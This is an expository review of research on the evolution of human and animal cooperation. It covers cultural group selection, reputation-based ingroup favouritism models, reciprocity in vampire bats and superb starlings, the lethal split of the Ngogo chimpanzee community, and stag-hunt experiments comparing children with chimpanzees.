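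Competition between such groups need not kill anyone. A successful group may absorb the members of a failed one and teach them its norms. Bell, Richerson and McElreath (2009), in *Culture rather than genes ...*, used the Price equation to compare cultural and genetic inheritance, and found much more scope for selection between groups on culture than on genes. They point out that the absorption of defeated groups helps to explain this difference, because it mixes the genes of neighbouring peoples while leaving their cultural differences intact. Richerson gives Roman law as an example of a norm that spread in several ways. It helped Rome to expand, the Church preserved it after the western empire fell, and medieval kings borrowed from it.

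Cultural group selection also offers an answer to the problem of too many equilibria. Boyd and Richerson showed that if people punish both norm-breakers and those who fail to punish norm-breakers, almost any norm can be stable, however useless. Competition between groups could then explain why useful norms are common. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* (2015), by Max Krasnow, Andrew Delton and colleagues, questions whether people really punish those who do not punish. It also argues that theorists moved on too quickly from an earlier model in which punishing free riders was enough to sustain a good deal of cooperation.

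Richerson and Boyd think culture then changed the genes. Once groups had norms, people who broke them lost status and became less attractive as mates. Selection within groups would have favoured people who learned norms easily and felt sympathy and loyalty. This would be a game-theoretic explanation of the capacities that social-cognitive theorists describe. It also avoids the problem of migration, because the genetic selection happens among individuals within a group.

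The theory's weakness is that so many outcomes seem compatible with it. A norm may spread by conquest, imitation or population growth, and historians can usually find some advantage in whichever norm spread. Researchers can test the theory when they derive a less obvious prediction from it. Handley and Mathew (2020) did this in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, which examined whether Kenyan herders cooperate more readily with culturally similar groups.

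### Markers and reputations

Groups can also matter because individuals can use group membership to decide whom to help. In 2006 Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod simulated individuals on a grid who each had one of four colours and played one-off Prisoner's Dilemmas with their neighbours. Each individual inherited its colour and two rules for whether to help, one for neighbours of its own colour and one for other neighbours. It could help everyone, nobody, only its own colour or only other colours. Offspring appeared next to their parents, with occasional mutations in their traits, and newcomers with random traits kept arriving.

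About three-quarters of the population ended up "ethnocentric", helping only their own colour. Hammond and Axelrod had built in no preference for similar individuals, no war between colours and no link between a colour and a rule. But because offspring lived near their parents, neighbours of the same colour were often relatives with the same rule. Colour was therefore a rough sign of kinship, and individuals who helped their own colour were mostly helping others who also helped.

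Andrew Bausch (2015) reports in *The Geography of Ethnocentrism* that more cooperation evolves when the model has no groups, and that the results depend on its assumptions about geography. Living near relatives may be enough to support cooperation, while the colour markers direct it towards some neighbours and away from others.

Reputation can produce favouritism towards one's own group even without kinship or markers of descent. *Ingroup favoritism and intergroup cooperation under indirect reciprocity based on group reputation* (Masuda, 2012) models a population so large that nobody meets the same person twice. People know the reputation of each member of their own group but judge an outsider by the reputation of the outsider's group. This assumption comes from social psychologists' finding that people see members of other groups as more alike than they are.

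Masuda checked all 65,536 combinations of 16 ways of acting and 4,096 ways of judging others. In 588 of them, people cooperated at least some of the time and no individual could gain by acting differently, provided that more than *c*/*b* of meetings took place within groups. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, that is more than a third of meetings. Masuda then tested these combinations against invasion by whole groups that behaved differently. In the surviving combinations with full cooperation inside groups, people helped outsiders always, half the time, or never, depending on the combination.

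Refusing all outsiders was stable only when people applied a double standard, in which refusing an insider in good standing earned a bad reputation but refusing an outsider did not. When everyone judged all refusals by the same standard, only full cooperation within and between groups was stable. Full cooperation also produces higher payoffs. If 60 per cent of meetings are within groups, people who help everyone earn an average of 2 per round, while those who help only insiders earn 1.2. Masuda's analysis shows which arrangements can last, but not which of them a population is likely to reach.

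Ingroup favoritism can arise without a double standard if gossip stays within groups. In *Groupwise information sharing promotes ingroup favoritism in indirect reciprocity*, Nakamura and Masuda (2012) assumed that each group forms its own opinion of everyone and occasionally makes mistakes. They compared the standing rule with "stern judging", under which helping a bad person is itself bad. Suppose that one group correctly thinks Carol is good while another mistakenly thinks she is bad. When a member of the first group helps her, the second group, if it uses stern judging, concludes that the helper is bad too. Such errors multiply until each group's opinions of outsiders are no better than chance. Its opinions of its own members stay accurate because they act on the same information that the group uses to judge them.

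People who follow stern judging therefore almost always help insiders but help outsiders half the time. The bias is tiny under the standing rule, which approves of helping a bad person. If 1 per cent of judgements are mistaken and half of all meetings are within groups, the rate of help is higher for insiders than for outsiders by about 2 percentage points under the standing rule and 49 under stern judging. Favouritism in these models comes from who knows what about whom, and doesn't require groups to compete or people to feel attached to their own group.

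### Repetition and competition together

Ancestral humans may have experienced both reciprocity and group competition, which are usually treated as rival explanations of generosity towards strangers. In *Super-additive cooperation* (2024), Charles Efferson, Helen Bernhard and colleagues modelled each separately and then together. They simulated 40 groups of 24 individuals under 936 combinations of conditions. Individuals played in pairs, each with one unit to spend per interaction. The first player gave any part of their unit to the second, who then gave something back, and the model doubled both gifts. A strategy consisted of an opening gift and a rule for responding to the partner's last gift.

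Three kinds of response matter most. Escalators tend to give more than they received, so two of them playing each other move towards full cooperation. De-escalators give less than they received, so two of them move towards giving nothing. "Ambiguous" players respond to small gifts with larger ones and to large gifts with smaller ones. For example, one might give 0.3 after receiving nothing and 0.7 after receiving a full unit. Two such players settle at giving 0.5 each.

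With repetition alone, partners who met 100 times often evolved to cooperate when the researchers excluded ambiguous strategies. When the researchers allowed them, cooperation appeared but never lasted. For example, suppose a strict escalator gives 0.1 after receiving nothing, a lenient one gives 0.9, and both give a full unit after receiving one. In a population where everyone gives everything, both types behave identically and end each interaction with 2 units, so selection does not stop the lenient type from becoming common by chance. The ambiguous player described above gets about 1.6 units per interaction against the strict escalator but 2.25 against the lenient one. Ambiguous players can therefore invade once escalators have become lenient, and de-escalators then replace the ambiguous players.

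Nowak's simulations of repeated games with only two choices produced lasting cooperation when populations were large and new strategies appeared often. Efferson and colleagues' conclusion that repeated interaction cannot explain the evolution of cooperation by itself is therefore too broad. Their new result does show that reciprocity is more fragile when people can give a little less instead of nothing, as they can with most real favours.

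**Group competition alone.** In this version, individuals played only one-off games and had separate strategies for insiders and outsiders. Neighbouring groups sometimes competed, and richer groups were more likely to win. Cooperation within groups evolved only if just a third of each group migrated, the richer group was very likely to win, and migration happened before people played. If people moved after playing, they carried the gains from cooperation into other groups, including rivals.

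Cooperation also suffered when groups stayed in one place, because a successful group then tended to compete against its own equally cooperative offshoots. But local competition does not always have this effect. In *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models*, Ispolatov, Simon and Doebeli (2026) arranged groups in a ring and had them play a Prisoner's Dilemma against their neighbours, so that a cooperative group helped the groups beside it to its own detriment. Cooperation survived when groups competed with their neighbours for space, even though it was at a disadvantage both within and between groups. This result required selection among neighbours but not selection across the whole population.

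When members of the same group met repeatedly and groups also competed, cooperation within groups often far exceeded the sum of what the two mechanisms produced separately. It could evolve from an entirely selfish population even when two-thirds of each group migrated. Repetition made cooperation possible, and competition removed groups in which ambiguous players had begun to undermine it. Differences between groups made up only 4 to 7 per cent of the variation in strategies. Such small differences can be enough because repetition already makes two outcomes possible, and group competition only has to tip the balance between them. In the two-group example, group competition has to sustain cooperation against a constant advantage for defectors.

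In the combined model, people typically evolved to open generously and escalate with insiders, and to open with little and de-escalate with outsiders. The researchers compared this pattern with the behaviour of the Ngenika and Perepka, two farming peoples about 30 kilometres apart in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea who remember no hostilities between them. Pairs of adults played the same game once for real money, knowing only which group their partner belonged to. Each player received five kina, about half a good day's wage for a labourer, and second players said in advance how they would respond to each possible gift.

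First players gave much more to insiders. Second players escalated with insiders and de-escalated with outsiders, which only the combined model had reliably predicted. This supports the theory better than a general finding that people favour their own group, because the theory also predicted how players would respond to each gift. But the experiment covered only two groups and one game, so it cannot show how that behaviour arose. The players could have learned local norms about insiders and outsiders, or felt more attached to their own people.

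### The dispute over group selection

Part of the dispute is about which of two equivalent calculations to use. In the two-group example, the average cooperator belongs to a group with 68 per cent cooperators, itself included, and the average defector to one with 32 per cent. The difference, 0.36, is the relatedness within groups. Each cooperator gives up 1 and produces a total benefit of 5 for the ten members. By Hamilton's rule, cooperation spreads because 0.36 × 5 = 1.8, which is more than 1. The Price equation gave the same answer, and the minimum of one-fifth for differences between groups is the relatedness at which 5*r* = 1.

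Masuda notes that this equivalence with kin selection holds for models in which offspring tend to end up in particular groups according to their genes. He treats models in which whole groups replace one another as a separate kind of group selection. Where the two methods are equivalent, no experiment can favor one over the other. Critics can fairly say that group selection adds no new force in such cases, and defenders that it makes the role of groups easier to see. Richerson accepts that part of the disagreement is about language, but thinks a substantial question remains about which processes shaped human societies.

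The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a more substantial objection in *The False Allure of Group Selection* (2012). He argues that natural selection explains apparent design through blind mutation and many generations of copying, but that human groups seldom work this way. Rome's leaders devised its institutions on purpose, and its success consisted of territory and power rather than many copies of itself with random variations. Pinker concludes that calling this group selection adds nothing to the ordinary historical account.

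This objection is stronger against loose talk of "successful" civilisations than against the formal models. The Price equation applies to any trait that some groups pass on more than others, whether or not anyone designed it. Richerson also questions how far institutions are designed. People usually change them piecemeal, grand plans often fail, and revolutionary governments tend to drift back towards older traditions.

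Pinker also disputes the idea that group selection gave individuals an instinct for self-sacrifice. If it had, he argues, people should volunteer to sacrifice themselves as readily as they eat or care for their children. Instead, men in tribal societies prefer low-risk ambushes, and states have relied on conscription, indoctrination and the execution of deserters. Soldiers who willingly risk their lives tend to do it for a few close comrades, whom they treat like brothers.

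Richerson answers with the example of the Turkana, herders in northern Kenya who go on cattle raids in parties of several hundred. About 2 per cent of the raiders die on each raid, many know few of the others, and no ruler can force them to go. Pinker also cites research on the Turkana, because some men do desert and their companions punish them for it. The case supports parts of both arguments. It fits poorly with theories of an instinct for self-sacrifice, including the one in Choi and Bowles's model, but it is what one would expect from cultural group selection, which relies on norms and punishment to keep people in line.

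In *Group Selection Theories are Now More Sophisticated, but are They More Predictive?*, the psychologist Michael Price (2012) asks what group selection predicts that individual selection does not. People contribute more when others are watching, punish free riders who threaten their own interests and seek out generous partners, as theories of individual advantage predict. Price also rejects generosity in anonymous one-off games as evidence for group selection, on much the same grounds as the mismatch hypothesis. The Papua New Guinea study partly meets his demand for a distinctive prediction, but it relies on the kind of game he distrusts.

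## Evidence from animals

The models in the last two sections do not require the players to be intelligent, so animals can be used to test the strategic account without the laws and moral teaching that complicate human cases. But the costs and benefits that a modeller assumes are very hard to measure in wild animals.

### Help among relatives

Hamilton's rule is the explanation best supported by the evidence from animals. Sterile worker ants and honeybees, the most extreme helpers in nature, raise their mother's offspring, and birds that help at another pair's nest usually help relatives. These animals don't have to calculate relatedness. A bird can follow the rule well enough by helping those it knew in the nest.

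*A cryptic role for reciprocal helping in a cooperatively breeding bird* (Earl, Carter and colleagues, 2025) compares relatedness with helping in superb starlings, which live in groups of 7 to 60 in central Kenya. Several pairs in a group may breed in the same season, while other members bring food to the nestlings and defend them from predators. Across 40 breeding seasons, the researchers watched 410 nests and recorded 563 birds helping. They estimated relatedness from DNA and family trees.

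Relatedness within the starlings' groups averaged only 0.08. By Hamilton's rule, kinship alone would favour helping a random groupmate only if the benefit were more than twelve times the cost. But the starlings helped relatives more, and an increase in relatedness from 0 to 0.19 was associated with a 76 per cent increase in the rate of helping.

Kinship still left much of the help unexplained. Among helpers living in the group where they hatched, females gave 55 per cent of their help to non-relatives and males gave 62 per cent. Even on days when a relative also had a nest, helpers assisted at a non-relative's nest 39 per cent of the time on average.

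### Favours between non-relatives

Vampire bats are the standard example of direct reciprocity. They feed only on blood, and when a bat fails to feed, a roost-mate will sometimes regurgitate blood for it. Wilkinson (1984), in *Reciprocal food sharing in the vampire bat*, reported that sharing among wild bats depended equally on relatedness and on the opportunity to return the favour.

There was little evidence that vampire bats shared food with non-relatives. Carter and Wilkinson (2013) report in *Does food sharing in vampire bats demonstrate reciprocity?* that 70 per cent of the 110 donations seen in the wild went from mothers to their own pups. Of 21 other donations between bats whose kinship and roosting habits were known, only one involved non-relatives. Wilkinson therefore also studied nine captive bats from two populations. Each night he withheld food from one bat, then returned that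 bat to the others, which had been fed. He saw 13 donations, 12 of them between bats from the same population. On six occasions a hungry bat could have received blood from an unrelated bat that it had fed before, and it did so on four.

In a much larger later experiment, described in *Food sharing in vampire bats*, Carter and Wilkinson (2013) fasted 20 bats one at a time over two years, in a colony whose members were all equally familiar with each other. The amount of food a bat had received from a partner was 8.5 times as important as relatedness in predicting how much it gave that partner. About 64 per cent of the pairs that shared food were unrelated, close to the 67 per cent expected if bats ignored kinship. Donors started the exchange more often than hungry bats did, so they were probably not giving in to pestering.

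But two bats might feed each other simply because they like roosting together, so to show reciprocity, an experimenter has to stop one bat from repaying and see whether its partner then gives less. In *Social benefits of non-kin food sharing by female vampire bats*, Carter and Wilkinson (2015) came close to this by fasting 14 females before, during and after a period in which they kept some of each female's past donors from feeding her. Females that had fed more non-relatives in earlier years had more donors during this period and received more food, so feeding non-relatives seems to work as insurance. The interruption also made donors' contributions more uneven, which leaves open how bats treat a partner that fails to repay.

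When a predator appears near a shoal of sticklebacks, a few of these small fish often leave the shoal to inspect it. Suppose the information is worth *B* to each of two fish, and the risk reduces a lone inspector's payoff by *C*, or each fish's payoff by *C*/2 if both go. Dugatkin and Alfieri point out that this is a Prisoner's Dilemma if *B* is less than *C* but greater than *C*/2. With *B* = 3 and *C* = 4, two fish that go together get 1 each. If only one goes, it gets −1 and the other gets 3.

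In 1987 the biologist Manfred Milinski used mirrors to test how single sticklebacks approached a live predator. A mirror parallel to the tank made a companion seem to swim alongside the fish, while an angled mirror made the companion seem to fall behind and turn away. The fish went closer to the predator when the reflection kept up, as a tit-for-tat player would. Lee Dugatkin found almost the same result in guppies a year later.

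However, a fish that merely dislikes being alone would behave the same way. A reflection also cannot make an independent choice, such as defecting first or making amends. And if *B* exceeds *C*, a fish gains by inspecting alone, so there is no dilemma. An older doubt about whether sticklebacks can tell each other apart has weakened. *Three-spined sticklebacks recognize familiar individuals by facial recognition* reports that they can, although another recent study found no sign of it.

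Laboratory animals usually defect in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, even when experimenters control the payoffs. In 2002 David Stephens, Colleen McLinn and Jeffery Stevens tested whether impatience was the reason. Captive blue jays played for food against an opponent that either reciprocated or always defected. In some conditions the jays could eat after each round, and in others the food piled up in view over several rounds before they could reach it. They kept cooperating at a high rate only when the opponent reciprocated and the food accumulated.

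This fits the condition for tit-for-tat that the chance of another round must exceed *c*/*b*. If an animal values food one round later at a third of its present value, a 90 per cent chance of another round has the same effect as a 30 per cent chance, which is too low when the benefit is three times the cost. The jays could therefore sustain reciprocity, but only after the experimenters had removed an obstacle that most animals face in the wild.

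Earl and colleagues found that superb starlings often go back to helping at other birds' nests after becoming breeders, which lets them repay help they received. Biologists had assumed that birds could not repay such help because breeders rarely become helpers again. Of the 528 pairs in which the researchers could have seen a returned favour, 142 exchanged help, with an average gap of 272 days. After the researchers allowed for kinship, the rate of helping was 169 per cent higher in these pairs than in others.

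Immigrants accounted for most of this pattern. Females that stayed in the group where they hatched never bred there, so nobody could repay them, and they favoured kin instead. The study also suggests that biologists had missed such exchanges because they take so long to detect. The preference for relatives was clear after three breeding seasons, but reciprocity took at least 27, or more than 13 years, to detect.

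### The sceptics' case

In 2003 the biologist Peter Hammerstein asked why three decades of theory had produced so few convincing examples of reciprocity in animals. Tim Clutton-Brock, who studies wild mammals, argued in 2009 that most supposed examples have simpler explanations. The partners may be relatives, or one may force the other to help. Both may gain immediately, as when two predators catch prey that neither could catch alone. The helper may also benefit from something the recipient would do anyway, which biologists call pseudo-reciprocity. For example, a bat that keeps a roost-mate alive continues to benefit from its warmth.

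According to *Game theory in biology*, a 2023 review, field experiments with pied flycatchers support the idea that neighbours reciprocate by joining each other's attacks on predators, known as mobbing. However, parents with a nest nearby often start the attack. Birds that join later face less danger and also gain from driving the predator away, so joining may benefit them even if the favour is never returned. Many of them belong to other species, which makes a long-running exchange of favours less likely.

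Hammerstein's puzzle may also have an evolutionary answer. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, André and Nolfi (2016) simulated robots controlled by evolving neural networks. Reciprocity could evolve in the simulations if it needed very few mutations, as most game-theoretic models assume, but not if it needed many. To play tit-for-tat, which a model can specify in one line, a real animal has to recognise its partner, remember what happened and adjust its behaviour.

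The newer data resolve some of these objections. Kinship cannot explain the results for captive bats or immigrant starlings, because the researchers measured and controlled for it. Coercion is a poor explanation for the bats' behavior, since donors usually initiate the help. Earl and colleagues also considered whether starlings that receive a lot of help become more helpful to everyone, but found that exchange with a particular partner predicted helping much better than the total help a bird received.

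Pseudo-reciprocity is harder to exclude. Starlings survive better in larger groups, so a bird may gain by helping any breeder. This does not explain why it prefers certain unrelated breeders, but those partners may provide some other benefit that nobody has measured. The study also counted a pair as reciprocating if help went both ways at any time, even if the return favour came after the help it was supposed to explain. It therefore shows that some pairs help each other for years, but not that one bird helps because the other did.

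Experiments that manipulate help can establish causation, though usually over days instead of years. In *Norway rats recruit cooperation partners based on previous receipt of help*, 19 female rats experienced one cooperative partner and one uncooperative one. They later preferred to work with the cooperative partner, and kinship made no difference. Earl and colleagues also describe an experiment on wild dwarf mongooses, in which researchers played recorded calls to make certain individuals seem to keep watch more often. Groupmates groomed those individuals more later that day.

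*Apes reciprocate food positively and negatively* cites evidence of reciprocal exchange in more than 160 species. The strength of that evidence depends on how reciprocity is defined. Some researchers count any two-way pattern of help, while others require proof that helping reduces the helper's reproductive success at the time. Carter and Wilkinson object that nobody has met the stricter standard for any form of cooperation.

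The sceptics are right that few animals have been clearly shown to use tit-for-tat, but they are less convincing when they treat other explanations for helping as replacements for reciprocity. Earl and colleagues point out that helping had to exist before animals could return it, so it probably began with kinship or shared benefits, and traces of these should remain wherever reciprocity evolved.

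*The role of future planning, patience, and risk tolerance for prospective reciprocity* reports that repaying past help is widespread across species, but that researchers have documented helping to earn a future favour only in humans.

### Bonds in place of accounts

Animals can repay favours without counting them. The primatologists Gabriele Schino and Filippo Aureli proposed that each act of help makes the recipient feel a little warmer towards the helper. These feelings build up over months or years, and the animal helps the partners it likes best. Its overall feeling towards a partner can reflect grooming, food and support in fights, which would be difficult to add up in a common unit. Over a long period help goes both ways, although no particular favour depends on the one before.

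A hungry vampire bat received food from an average of four partners in each trial. The amount it got from a partner was only weakly related to the amount it had last given that partner, but the balance between giving and receiving was much clearer over longer periods.

In *Development of New Food-Sharing Relationships in Vampire Bats* (2020), Carter, Farine and colleagues observed how unfamiliar bats begin to share food. They caught 27 females at two distant sites in Panama, introduced strangers to each other and fasted individuals repeatedly over 15 months. Of the possible pairs of wild-caught adults, 78 per cent formed new grooming relationships, but only 16 per cent began sharing food. As one bat groomed another more, the other became more likely to feed it. This grooming stopped increasing after the first food donation.

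Bats that had no familiar companions with them accepted strangers sooner. The new pairs that shared food took an average of 18 days to do so in small cages and 232 days in a large mixed group. The researchers interpret the slow start as "raising the stakes", in which an animal risks a little grooming before it risks a meal. Because they had not blocked repayment within chosen pairs, this experiment could not show that a bat stops investing in a partner that gives nothing back.

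Spending time together can be enough to create a bond. Carter, Ripperger and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐term cooperative relationships among vampire bats are not strongly predicted*, describe an experiment that put bats from three sites into random trios in small cages for a week. Those bats went on grooming each other more after they returned to the main group. How strangers behaved in their first six hours together did not clearly predict their relationship over the next ten months. Ripperger and Carter (2021), in *Social foraging in vampire bats is predicted by long-term cooperative relationships*, found that the bonds also carry over into the wild, where they predict which bats meet while foraging.

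Attachment can last as a way of managing help only if it also resists exploitation. Leimar and Bshary (2024), in *Social bond dynamics and the evolution of helping*, modelled this with simulated animals that fed hungry groupmates. Each donation strengthened the bond for both giver and receiver, through a process similar to conditioning. Animals asked their closest partners first and gave more to them. They could also evolve to give less to a partner that had taken far more than it had returned. New members had parents drawn at random from the whole population, so kinship played no part.

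Helping evolved in groups of 24 that divided into resting places with about four animals each. The total help that partners gave and received was strongly correlated (0.77), although individual exchanges were often unequal. When all 24 shared one resting place, helping almost disappeared. The animals evolved to start new relationships too readily, which left little reason to invest in old ones. Helping returned when the researchers made them prefer established partners.

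Unlike real bats, the simulated animals gave newcomers nearly the maximum from the beginning. Their day-to-day giving depended mostly on attachment, but they also kept loose track of the balance in each relationship and gave less when it became too one-sided.

A biologist who records only which bats feed which others may find the returns that a game-theoretic model requires, even if the bats respond only to familiarity and liking. The strategic account is therefore compatible with evidence that bats form attachments, and balanced returns do not show that bats calculate. These attachments are to individuals, however, so a bat could have several close partners without any idea of belonging to a group.

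### Group boundaries in chimpanzees and bonobos

Chimpanzees treat outsiders as a class. Males spend their lives in the community where they were born. Members of a community split up and rejoin during the day, but *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* describes how they become more cohesive when they patrol the border of their territory, travelling silently towards areas that neighbours also use. Encounters between communities are hostile and sometimes fatal.

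Killing neighbours can benefit the whole community. *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression* (2025) examined the Ngogo chimpanzee community in Uganda's Kibale National Park after its members had killed many of their neighbours and taken over some of their land. Females then had more offspring, and more of the infants survived. A male that stays at home can share in such gains, so patrolling resembles a public goods game. Patrolling may still benefit the individual male if enough of the extra infants are his own or his relatives'. One community's history cannot show whether competition between groups favoured patrolling, as it does in Choi and Bowles's model.

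The Ngogo community later split, with fatal results. It had grown to nearly 200 chimpanzees, far more than usual, and contained two loose clusters, Western and Central. According to *When Former Friends Become Enemies*, about 29 per cent of individuals changed cluster from one year to the next, and 44 per cent of the infants born between 2004 and 2014 had parents from different clusters. On 24 June 2015 the clusters met near the middle of their range. The Western chimpanzees ran, the Central ones chased them, and the two groups then avoided each other for six weeks.

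By 2018 the Ngogo chimpanzees had split into two groups, with 83 in the Western group and 107 in the Central one. *Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees* (Sandel, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Western group then made 24 attacks and killed at least seven mature males and 17 infants. *Rare, violent rift discovered in Ngogo chimpanzee group from 'Chimp Empire'* (ASU News, 2026) notes that the Western group, though smaller, was more cohesive. Earlier friendships did not prevent the killing. In *What can a chimpanzee civil war teach us about ourselves?*, Dunn (2026) describes two males, Morton and Garrison, who were friends before the split put them in different groups. Members of Garrison's group killed Morton in 2024.

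The cause of the split among the Ngogo chimpanzees remains uncertain. UT Austin's *First Clearly Documented Split in World’s Largest Known Chimpanzee Community* (2026) mentions the deaths in 2014 of several males who may have linked the clusters, and a change in the male hierarchy in 2015. Genetic evidence suggests that chimpanzee communities split only about once every 500 years. The only earlier report came from Gombe in Tanzania in the 1970s, where researchers had been feeding the animals. Aaron Sandel, who led the Ngogo study, advises against calling the conflict a civil war, but thinks it shows that changing relationships can produce deadly hostility without language, ethnicity or ideology. He also thinks these factors may matter less in human wars than people suppose.

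The first part of that argument is stronger than the second. The split shows that chimpanzees can divide without cultural markers, but something unnecessary in one species can still be a powerful cause in another. It is also unclear what the chimpanzees understood. Sandel and colleagues write of shifting "group identities", but by 2018 no friendly relationships remained between the two sides, so a Western male might have attacked Morton either as a member of the other group or as an individual with whom he no longer had a bond. *Social learning community detection with nonlinear interaction* (2026) describes an algorithm that recovered the division from records of which chimpanzees spent time near each other in 2015, without any group labels. Individual ties therefore contained enough information to define the two sides, whether or not the chimpanzees had any concept of them.

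Bonobos, which are as closely related to humans as chimpanzees are, can cooperate across groups. In 2023 Liran Samuni and Martin Surbeck reported that wild bonobos in the Democratic Republic of the Congo groomed members of another group, shared food with them and supported them in conflicts, without any immediate return. Those who cooperated most within their own group also tended to cooperate most with the other group, and they formed ties with outsiders who were similarly cooperative. This resembles partner choice, in which individuals choose partners more for their record of cooperation than for their group.

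*Oxytocin activity is not linked to out-group prosociality in wild bonobos* (2025) examines a hormone that helps to regulate cooperative group defence in chimpanzees and humans. Bonobos' oxytocin activity did not increase when another group was present. They also formed fewer alliances at those times, some of which included outsiders, so they do not seem to have been uniting against the other group.

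Group membership clearly affects how chimpanzees and bonobos behave, but familiarity and individual bonds could explain most of these effects. They could not explain the results of Tajfel's minimal-group experiments, in which people favoured anonymous members of a group that had only just been created. Even if an animal favoured strangers from its own group, that would not prove it has a social identity. Ants accept colony members they have never met because those members carry the right scent, and an ant can do this without thinking of itself as part of a "we".

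## Comparisons of children with great apes

Field observers can seldom tell whether an animal thinks of itself as part of a "we". The psychologist Michael Tomasello and his colleagues have tried to find out by giving young children and great apes similar tasks. They conclude that even small children treat a partner in ways that other apes do not, and they have based a theory of human evolution on this difference.

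### Joint agency and collective agency

Tomasello's central idea is shared agency, which he also calls shared intentionality: the ability to pursue a goal as "ours", with each partner regulating the other's behaviour as well as their own. *Response to commentators* (Tomasello, 2018) illustrates it with an example from the philosopher John Searle. When rain starts in a park, people run to the only shelter, each to stay dry. A dance troupe might make the same movements in a performance, but its members would be pursuing a goal together. Because the two cases look alike from outside, researchers check for other signs of a shared goal, such as whether partners communicate about the task and whether they keep going until both have a reward.

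Li, Grueneisen and Tomasello (2026), in *Evolutionary foundations of social identity*, argue that shared agency evolved in two steps. The first, joint agency, began about two million years ago, when early humans started to hunt or scavenge large animals in small groups. They model this as a stag hunt, in which partners get the better food only if both give up a safer option. In their account, people who were good at forming a working "we" ate better and left more offspring.

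Hunters who need each other also have a reason to help each other outside the hunt. In *Two Key Steps in the Evolution of Human Cooperation*, Tomasello, Melis and colleagues (2012) express this as *sB* > *C*, which is Hamilton's rule with relatedness replaced by *s*, the helper's stake in the other person's survival. This resembles pseudo-reciprocity, because the partner will join later hunts for their own benefit anyway.

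The second step, collective agency, came about 130,000 years ago. Successful foraging had made groups larger and more numerous, so groups competed with each other and their members no longer all knew one another. Language, clothing and customs came to mark who belonged. Li and colleagues, like Caporael and colleagues, think selection favoured people who were good at belonging to a group. They conclude that the original social identity was a moral identity, a view of oneself as a cooperative group member who ought to meet the group's standards. They think this goes beyond managing a reputation, because people come to hold the standards as their own and feel guilty when they fall short.

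Tomasello's theory takes its selection pressures from game theory and its mechanism from psychology, so it is compatible with strategic accounts of why cooperation was beneficial. He says he is interested in the proximate mechanisms, and accepts that kin selection and group selection may have helped produce them. The experiments provide evidence about a narrower claim, that humans have a mechanism for cooperating that other apes lack.

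### The stag hunt with food

Bullinger, Wyman and colleagues (2011), in *Coordination of Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) in a Stag Hunt Game*, turned the stag hunt into a foraging task. Each chimpanzee in a pair was eating a poor food when a better one appeared, which the two could reach only by pulling together. A chimpanzee that left the poor food lost it for good, and got nothing if its partner stayed behind. Both went for the better food in 91 per cent of trials. They did not signal to each other first; one went and the other followed.

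In *Coordination Strategies of Chimpanzees and Human Children in a Stag Hunt Game*, Duguid, Wyman and colleagues (2014) gave 20 pairs of four-year-olds a similar task, with rice puffs as the safe food and gummy bears as the better one. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees and, like them, communicated little beforehand. The researchers then made the game riskier for ten chimpanzees, tested in different pairings, and for 24 new pairs of children. They improved the safe food, removed the sounds that gave away a partner's choice, and in some trials blocked the players' view of each other.

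| | Chimpanzees, low risk | Chimpanzees, high risk | Children, low risk | Children, high risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both went for the better food | 91% | 53% | 96% | 85% |
| Only one went | 7% | 32% | 3% | 7% |
| Either communicated before anyone moved | 0% | 0% | 4% | 48% |

In the risky game, each chimpanzee went for the better food 69 per cent of the time. If partners had chosen independently at that rate, they would have made different choices in 43 per cent of trials, so the observed 32 per cent is only a modest improvement. For the children, the expected rate was 21 per cent and the observed rate was 7 per cent. Before leaving the safe food, children typically told their partner something like "the balls are there" (the gummy bears came in red balls), which ensured that both knew the better food was there. Chimpanzees sometimes clapped or called, but only once they were waiting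 at the better food.

When the risk was low, similar incentives produced similar cooperation in both species, as game theory would predict. The species differed only when success required partners to make sure that each would cooperate. Language gave the children an obvious advantage here, since a chimpanzee might want to coordinate but have no signal for it. Talking doesn't fully explain the children's success, however, because they succeeded without it in more than a third of trials. Children who failed the practice trials also got an extra round in which an adult announced that the gummy bears had arrived, which may have taught some of them what to say.

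Brosnan, Parrish and colleagues (2011), in *Comparative Economics*, removed most of the advantages that people usually have in such comparisons. Capuchin monkeys, chimpanzees and American students chose between two tokens without being told what the tokens did. If both players chose "stag", each earned 4 units of food or money. A player who chose "hare" always earned 1, and a player who chose stag alone earned nothing. With these payoffs, stag earns more on average if the partner is more than one-quarter likely to choose it.

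Only one of 6 capuchin pairs and 2 of 14 chimpanzee pairs came to favour the stag outcome. Among the students, 5 of 26 pairs reached it in at least three-quarters of their rounds, while 8 pairs never reached it in 40 rounds. The students sat side by side and nobody had forbidden them to talk, but only two pairs talked.

Duguid and colleagues reply that Brosnan's players did not know the payoffs, whereas their own had learned in training that getting the better food took two players. They are probably right, which means that the token game tested how well players discover the rules as much as how well they coordinate. It also means that humans do better in ordinary experiments partly because they receive instructions. Some dogs also reach the better outcome in the stag hunt, or assurance game, according to *Some dogs can find the payoff-dominant outcome in the Assurance game*, so success alone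 does not prove that players share a goal.

### Dividing the rewards of joint work

A partnership also has to survive the division of the rewards. Hamann, Warneken and colleagues (2011), in *Collaboration encourages equal sharing in children but not in chimpanzees*, built a device that left one child with three marbles and the other with one, and watched whether the child with three handed one over. Some pairs had pulled a rope together to get the marbles, some had each pulled a separate rope, and some had found the marbles already there when they arrived. Three-year-olds shared more after pulling together than in the other two conditions. Two-year-olds showed this pattern in one study but not in a second.

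To test whether children share only to keep their partner pulling in the next round, the researchers ran a version with a single round, using only three-year-olds who understood that no marbles would be left afterwards. The lucky child evened out the marbles in 9 of 12 pairs that had worked together and in 3 of 12 that had worked side by side.

Twelve chimpanzees faced a similar problem with grapes, one of which landed on a see-saw between two rooms. When both animals could tip the see-saw, the unlucky partner usually grabbed the grape, and the lucky one willingly let it go in only 4 per cent of trials. When only the lucky one could tip the see-saw, it took the grape 98 per cent of the time. When the lucky one could not get the grape for itself, it passed the grape to its partner in 17 per cent of trials. Working together made no detectable difference in any version.

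The comparison is good but not exact. The chimpanzees were not tested working separately, and they shared so rarely that a small effect would have been hard to detect. Sharing also meant giving up toys for the children but food for the chimpanzees. National Geographic's *Children share when they work together, chimps do not* replies that children in another experiment shared food as readily as other items.

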